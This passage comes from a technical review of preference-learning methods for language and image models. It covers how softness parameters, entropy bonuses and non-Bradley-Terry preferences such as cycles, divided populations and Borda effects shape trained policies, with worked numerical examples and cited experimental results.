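Failed attempts do not count towards coverage, so the lower success rate at c = 0 accounts for part of its lower coverage. The success rates have standard errors of about two percentage points, so the difference between 90 and 92 per cent is not meaningful. Coverage, however, differs substantially between c = 1 and c = 0.5.

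Ko and colleagues also varied β, the multiplier on the log-odds in the loss, from 0.1 to 1. Success changed only slightly and coverage hardly at all. The same change in DPO would move the end point a long way, but in DDO it has no effect on the end point for pairs of successful actions, because β appears in both the soft label and the prediction. For example, when the reference odds are 9 to 1 and the target is 3 to 1, the label for the favoured action is 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.25 at β = 1, but the policy matches either label at odds of 3 to 1. The small effect of β is therefore a property of this loss and does not show that β matters little elsewhere. For pairs of a success and a failure, the label is always 1, so the odds still depend on when training stops.

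### Image generators trained towards a softmax

Li and colleagues tested TMPO, their method for matching a softmax of rewards, with groups of 27 images per prompt. Its target is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward, so their β is the inverse of the softness parameter. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, as the reward. One comparison method, Flow-GRPO, maximises the reward with a KL penalty. The two diversity scores measure distances between images of the same prompt, one in visual structure and the other in meaning.

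| Model | PickScore | Structural diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.60 | −0.056 | 0.214 |
| Flow-GRPO | 24.21 | −0.107 | 0.209 |
| TMPO, β fixed at 1 | 23.89 | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| TMPO, β increased during training | 24.28 | 0.204 | 0.252 |

Both versions of TMPO produced more varied images than the original model, which is possible in principle for a method that targets rewards without a reference model. However, when the researchers trained for accurate text in images, Flow-GRPO was slightly more accurate than TMPO (94.0 against 93.5 per cent).

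Only the last two rows here test softness. The sharper target gave higher reward and higher diversity, though the rise in diversity is small enough to be noise. A sharper target should raise reward but lower diversity. The run with β = 1 may have made less progress, since Li and colleagues report that the flatter target slowed the improvement in reward.

A method that improves both reward and diversity may not have escaped the trade-off between them. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) proposes to find the policy with the highest entropy among those with at least RLHF's average reward and at most RLHF's divergence from the reference model, and proves that its entropy is at least as high as RLHF's. But if RLHF has reached its exact optimum, the two policies are the same, because any policy that meets both conditions scores at least as well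 as RLHF's on reward minus β times the divergence, and only RLHF's optimal policy maximises that score. So if a softer method beats RLHF on diversity without losing reward or moving further from the reference model, RLHF's training must have stopped short of its optimum.

### Entropy bonuses and sampling temperature

Whether an entropy bonus helps depends on the task. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested one with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and worsened them on MATH500, a set of competition problems. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. The paper's explanation is that variety helps when a problem has many correct solutions and mostly adds errors when it has few. Its tests on a few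 other datasets support this. The explanation only partly matches the pattern in SPL's mathematics results, because those varied with difficulty rather than the number of solutions.

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) added an entropy term to the preference training of coding agents. Agents trained this way made more varied attempts at the same problem and gained more from repeated attempts. Raising the sampling temperature of a model trained without the term did not produce the same gain. As in SPL's experiments, adding softness in training had a different effect from adding it in sampling.

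Practitioners have also found the weight of the bonus hard to set. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of lessons from reinforcement learning on language models, reports that a constant bonus either failed to stop the policy from collapsing or made it write noise. It argues that no constant weight can work, because the pressure towards collapse varies during training. The noise may still be consistent with the theory, in which every positive weight α has a stable optimum, the softmax of r/α. Over all possible texts, that optimum may itself be mostly noise, so an "explosion" of entropy can result from successful optimisation.

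The theory also assumes that rewards stay fixed. In self-consistency training, a model is rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, so the reward for an answer rises as the answer becomes more popular. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses this case for a policy with ten possible answers, one leading and the other nine equally likely. It finds that an entropy bonus is useful only at weights between 0.363 and 0.546. With fixed rewards there would be no such thresholds, and the policy would become gradually flatter as the weight increased.

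The same paper shows that sampling at a higher temperature during this kind of training does not prevent collapse when the log-probabilities in the loss use that temperature too. Collapse happened faster at higher temperatures. The leading answer took 950 steps to exceed 99.9 per cent probability at temperature 1, 300 steps at 1.2 and 100 steps at 2.

### Do trained policies have the predicted odds?

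To test the softmax result directly, researchers would need to collect many labels on each of a set of pairs, train policies at several values of α and plot each policy's log-odds against the labellers'. With SPO's preference loss, the points for each α should lie on a line with a slope of 1/α. The experiments with SPO, SPL and DDO did not include this comparison. Xiao and colleagues ran the closest test on a real language model, measuring how far a policy's preferences were from a reward model's. They found a poor match, but they varied the threshold for counting a text as meaningful rather than α.

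SPL's calibration results measure something different, though they are sometimes relevant to the same question. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct 70 per cent of the time. Slocum and colleagues asked their UltraFeedback models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. They compared the probabilities the models gave to the letters A to D with the correct answers. DPO worsened calibration. Raising α/β reduced the error, and the softer models became better calibrated than the model before preference training. Accuracy stayed about the same, and was slightly higher than DPO's when α/β was just above 1.

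This is good evidence that a larger α reduces overconfidence. It doesn't show that the policy matched the labellers, because the test compared confidence with the facts rather than anyone's preferences. It also doesn't show that changing α works better than changing the temperature, which has the same effect when the whole answer is one letter. The experiment compared SPL with DPO and the model before preference training, but not with DPO at a higher temperature.

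Slocum and colleagues also tested how varied their models' political opinions were. The models wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each response agreed with the statement. On the median statement, the ratings were about as spread out for SPL with α/β = 2 as for DPO at temperature 1.4, and both were more spread out than for ordinary DPO. The SPL responses were more coherent than those from DPO at temperature 1.4. The researchers did not compare the spread with the opinions of any population, so the results do not show whether the softer models represented minority views in proportion or gave them too much weight.

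## What does the policy learn when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry?

We can compute SPO's preference loss for any preferences, but a policy can represent only those that follow Bradley-Terry. Its predicted odds between two answers are the ratio of their probabilities, raised to the power α, so the odds of A over C always equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. These are Bradley-Terry preferences in which answer y has reward α log π(y). If the labellers' preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, training finds the policy whose predictions are closest to them.

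Substituting r(y) = α log π(y) into the loss gives the usual loss for fitting a reward model, apart from the factor 1/α. The best-fitting rewards are therefore the same for every α, and the ideal policy is still a softmax of r/α, but r is now a compromise between inconsistent comparisons.

### The best-fitting rewards

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, make "closest" precise. They prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the labellers' preference probability for each pair and the model's prediction, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Common pairs therefore have more influence on the result when no policy can fit every pair.

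When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, SPO's symmetric weights μ also affect what the policy learns, because they act like a change in how often each pair appears. The suggested weights depend on the policy's probabilities, so even the best-fitting rewards can vary with α when those weights are used.

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated preferences over 16 items. They then altered the preferences so that they no longer followed Bradley-Terry but had the same best-fitting rewards. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases. The predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Most of the second error would remain even with more data.

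They also show that the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to hold if the winning answer comes from one source and the losing answer comes independently from another. The reward is then the logarithm of the winning source's probability for an answer divided by the losing source's. A developer can arrange this by using a good model's answers as winners and a weaker model's as losers. Suppose the good model gives A, B and C 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and the weak one gives them 20, 30 and 50 per cent of the time. The ratios are 3, 1 and 0.2, so SPO's preference loss with α = 1 leads to a policy that gives A, B and C about 71, 24 and 5 per cent of the time. This policy is more lopsided than either source, and it matches preferences that no person expressed. If the developer instead makes each winner by editing the loser, the two answers are no longer independent and the Bradley-Terry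 model may fail.

### Cycles

Suppose there are three equal groups of labellers. From best to worst, the first group ranks three answers A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Multiplying the labellers' odds round the cycle gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For any policy, the same product is

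(π(A)/π(B)) × (π(B)/π(C)) × (π(C)/π(A)) = 1,

and raising it to the power α still gives 1. No policy can fit these preferences at any α. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* states the general rule: this 2026 paper shows that exact Bradley-Terry rewards exist only if the log-odds sum to zero round every cycle of compared answers.

The choice of pairs alone decides which answer, if any, the policy favours. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the answers equal rewards, so the policy gives each a third of the probability whatever α is. If the dataset compares only A with B and B with C, the policy at α = 1 gives A 57 per cent, B 29 per cent and C 14 per cent. If it compares only B with C and C with A, B gets 57 per cent instead.

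The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) can represent cycles by assigning each answer a vector instead of a single score. In the two-dimensional version, the log-odds of one answer over another are the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three vectors of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, give log-odds of 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which is the cycle above. Bradley-Terry is the special case where one coordinate is the same for every answer. On a test of cyclic preferences, the general model was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

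Such a model predicts which answer people prefer, but it doesn't determine how a policy should use the predictions. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes the maximal lottery, a distribution over answers from voting theory. On average, its answers win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other policy. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this distribution by comparing its answers with those from versions of itself. In the cycle, the lottery gives each answer a probability of one third, regardless of how often each pair appears, as long as the win rates are accurate.

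*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem in favour of maximal lotteries when annotators' hidden utilities differ. In the worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to that of the maximal lottery grows about half as fast as the annotators' consistency, and no rule that uses one comparison per annotator can do better. Without a KL penalty, Bradley-Terry reward learning has a worst-case ratio at least twice as large when annotators are very consistent. But maximal lotteries lack the kind of softness that α controls. If a majority of 51 per cent prefers one answer to every other, the lottery gives that answer all the probability.

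### A divided population

Preferences can violate Bradley-Terry without forming a cycle. Suppose that 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, the other 40 per cent rank them C, B, A, and nobody makes mistakes. Then 60 per cent prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each comparison. Given the first two odds, Bradley-Terry would require odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for A over C.

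If each pair is equally common, the best fit has odds of 1.31 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and 1.72 to 1 for A over C. This gives the following policies:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first choices | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Policy at α = 1 | 42.7% | 32.5% | 24.8% |
| Policy at α = 0.5 | 52% | 30% | 18% |
| Policy at α = 0.1 | 93.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |

At α = 1 the policy gives B, which is nobody's first choice, about a third of the probability. Changing α doesn't fix this. B's reward is halfway between the other two, so B is always at least as likely as C. Slocum and colleagues describe α = 1 as proportional representation, which is accurate for two answers. With three, the policy roughly follows support in pairwise comparisons, which can be very different from the shares of people who hold each opinion.

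The misfit would be hard to notice in practice. The fitted model predicts that 57, 57 and 63 per cent of people prefer the first answer in the three pairs, while the true figure is 60 per cent for each. A pair would need about 900 labels for a gap of this size to be twice the standard error.

Fitting the pairs better wouldn't recover the first choices either. Another population could be split equally among the five rankings other than C, B, A. Again 60 per cent would prefer A to B, 60 per cent B to C and 60 per cent A to C, but the first choices would now split 40/40/20 among A, B and C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from cases like this that no method that learns only from pairwise win rates can match the first choices of every population.

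The two populations do differ in how individuals combine their answers. If each labeller compares both A with B and B with C, 60 per cent of the first population will prefer A to B and B to C, compared with 20 per cent of the second. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, under some conditions, to identify the whole mix of opinions. To use these results, datasets would have to record which labels came from the same person.

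### The Borda count

If the two answers in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rates, however badly it fits, as in the earlier example with a near-copy of A. It does so because each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one at the minimum of the loss, and a higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against any set of opponents. This is the ranking given by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Under the same assumption, SPO's preference loss also ranks answers by their Borda scores at every α. Halpern and colleagues show that in RLHF the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference model's, rather than the policy itself, follows the Borda order.

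The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others reject, which is why B did well in the divided population. Supporters see this as a way to find a compromise, and critics say it rewards blandness.

The Borda winner can also lose to another answer in a majority vote. Suppose that 60 per cent of people rank the answers A, B, C and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others with 60 per cent support, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, for an average of 70 per cent. B therefore has the highest reward, and at α = 1 the policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 38, 51 and 11 per cent. At α = 0.1, the odds of B over A are 21 to 1, although most people prefer A. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers drawn for comparison, B is compared with C less often and A gets the highest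 reward.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that the learned ranking fully matches a group's ranking once that group provides a large enough share of the data. For the group that ranks A first here, their formula gives a threshold of two thirds, which is exact in this example. If the group's share is p, A's average win rate is p and B's is 1 − p/2, so A leads when p is above 2/3. Above the threshold, the minority still affects the sizes of the rewards, and therefore the policy at α = 1, but it has almost no influence on the policy when α is very small.

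### Should the policy reproduce disagreement?

People who disagree about the right value of α often also have different explanations for why labellers give conflicting answers. If labellers have different values, a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer leaves out everyone else's views. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on how to reduce income inequality, where 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. They argue that a model that answers "a higher minimum wage" 99 per cent of the time could reinforce the dominant view as more people rely on such models for information. Xiao and colleagues give the practical example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. The chain needs to know whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80, and a model that distorts these proportions would give it bad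 advice.

The restaurant example is a better reason for a model to know preferences accurately than to choose its answers at random. A model could reply every time that 80 per cent of customers prefer the meat dish, which would be deterministic and still give the right proportions. The case for α = 1 is stronger when the model must repeatedly pick one of several acceptable answers, such as when it writes stories or offers suggestions.

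Kim and colleagues also argue that when opinion is almost evenly split, a tiny change in the data can switch a sharp policy from one answer to the other, which gives groups a reason to misreport their preferences. In a simulation of film recommendations, a group that misreported raised its favourite's probability by 0.061 on average under RLHF, and by less than 0.001 under a softer policy that Kim and colleagues designed.

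But a policy with α = 1 also reproduces labellers' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues suggest this is one reason the quality of their models fell at large α. They compare the effect of a smaller α to a majority vote. The comparison holds for two answers, but for three or more, a small α selects the Borda winner, which may not be the majority's favourite.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. This ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win, as Halpern and colleagues explain, so A would come first in the last example. It also turns every win rate into 0 or 1, so α no longer determines an end point unless the majority preferences contain a cycle. The same happens when each pair has a single label.

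Labelling mistakes justify some sharpening. If people truly split 80/20 and each labeller presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, the recorded split is 74/26, and an α of about 0.75 would restore the original odds of 4 to 1. If they press the wrong button 20 per cent of the time, α would need to be about 0.54. One α can't correct every pair exactly, since a 99/1 split would need more sharpening than an 80/20 split. But random mistakes at these rates don't justify an α of 0.1 if the aim is to represent people's real views. A value that small makes sense when a question has one right answer and most labellers can recognise it, because then all disagreement is error.

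### How often labellers disagree

Both sides cite a disagreement rate of 37 per cent but describe it differently. Slocum and colleagues call it disagreement between raters in HH-RLHF. Xiao and colleagues say that annotators disagree with each other 37 per cent of the time and with researchers 23 per cent of the time. The original dataset paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. The 37 per cent is therefore disagreement between researchers and crowdworkers, and Xiao and colleagues mislabel it. It measures how often two crowdworkers would disagree only if researchers and crowdworkers judge answers alike.

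*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that labellers agreed with each other 72 per cent of the time on which of two summaries was better. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. A gain of about this size would be expected whether labellers disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. If all pairs were equally hard, 72 per cent agreement would mean that each labeller chose the more popular summary 83 per cent of the time, and the majority of three would match a similar researcher about 78 per cent of the time. The prediction is the same if nobody makes mistakes and 83 per cent of people firmly prefer one of the two summaries.

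In the same work, researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80 per cent on the easiest, but about 95 per cent when they had discussed the comparisons. Discussion can correct oversights more easily than it can change values, which suggests that much of the disagreement about summaries was error. However, some researchers may have simply deferred to their colleagues. Summaries also have fairly clear standards, so discussion might not produce the same agreement on political questions.

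Even perfect matching would represent only the people who labelled the data. In the HH-RLHF project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80 per cent of the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's study of its InstructGPT model, used about 40 contractors, whom the researchers selected partly for their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. A policy with α = 1 would give weight to minorities among these workers, whose views may be quite different from those of minorities in the public.

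### Methods that aim for proportional policies

Pairwise data can't determine the exact share of people who rank each answer first, so Kim and colleagues use an upper limit on it. Everyone who ranks an answer first must prefer it to every other answer, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate. Their method makes each answer's probability proportional to this limit. In the divided population the limits are 60, 40 and 40 per cent, which gives a policy of 43/29/29. Each answer's probability is then at least 71 per cent of its share of first choices, for any population with these win rates. Under SPO with α = 1, C's probability is only 62 per cent of its share when the first choices are 60/0/40.

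Kim and colleagues also prove that proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If a majority prefers one answer to each of the others, majority rule requires the policy to give that answer every time, and people with a different first choice get nothing. They therefore add a parameter that sharpens the policy towards the majority's favourite. (They call it β, but unlike α or a KL coefficient, a larger value means a sharper policy.)

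They measured proportionality by the worst-off answer, as its probability under the policy divided by its share of first choices. With 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the softest policy scored 0.49 and won 60 per cent of comparisons with a randomly chosen film. The sharpest won 78 per cent but scored zero. They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model:

| Data | Win rate, proportional method | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional method | Proportionality, DPO |
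|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours (simulated people) | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise in answers | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style of answers | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The win rates are against the original model. On the colour questions, the proportional method lost many comparisons and still gave the worst-off colour only 9 per cent of its share. It did better on the style questions, with little loss in win rate, but GPT-4.1 had to classify those answers into groups, which adds noise to the proportionality score.

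Another approach is to separate labelling errors from differences in values. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that fit several reward models, each for a different part of the population, and then sample from the resulting policies. In the divided population, one policy would favour A and the other C, and using them 60 and 40 per cent of the time would match people's first choices. Each policy could have a small α to remove labelling errors, because the mixture would preserve the differences in values. But this approach needs information about which people hold which views, and pairwise win rates alone don't provide it.

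### A preference for familiar text

Labellers may also share a bias, which neither a majority vote nor a proportional policy would remove. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) summarises work from 2025 that traces the loss of variety in trained models partly to labellers' preference for familiar text, or "typicality bias".

To see how this interacts with α, suppose that labellers add b log π_ref(y) to the reward of each answer, so that text the reference model finds likely gets a bonus. SPO's preference loss then leads to a policy proportional to

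π_ref(y)^(b/α) exp(r(y)/α),

where r is the reward without the bias. The reference model now affects the policy even though the loss doesn't contain it. DPO includes the reference model already, so the exponent on π_ref becomes 1 + b/β.

If two answers are equally good but one is ten times as likely under the reference model, then with b = 0.1 labellers prefer the more likely answer by 1.26 to 1. A policy trained with SPO's preference loss at α = 1 reproduces these odds, including the labellers' bias toward familiar text. At α = 0.1 the odds are 10 to 1, and with DPO at β = 0.1 they are 100 to 1. Raising α weakens the effect of the bias, but it weakens the effect of the labellers' other preferences just as much.

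A test of how well the Bradley-Terry model fits wouldn't detect this bias because, as *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes, Bradley-Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent preference for familiar formats. The learned scores rank a worse answer above a better one whenever the worse answer's advantage in familiarity outweighs the difference in quality. A developer could subtract an estimate of the bias, but would first have to measure it by comparing answers of equal quality. One of the methods with separate weights for entropy and the reference model makes a similar correction for length.

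It is hard to tell how much of the lost variety comes from the bias toward familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for 40 to 79 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers to a question had essentially the same meaning. A small β would produce this pattern even if the labels were unbiased. Familiarity is also partly a sign of quality, because very improbable text is often incoherent. Removing the whole preference for familiar text could therefore make a model worse.

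Using a language model as the labeller may not avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* describes earlier evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. In its own experiments, preference training and related steps made a model's writing more predictable but hardly changed which text it preferred as a judge. SPO's main experiment used labels from GPT-4, so the policies trained on them may have learned a similar preference.
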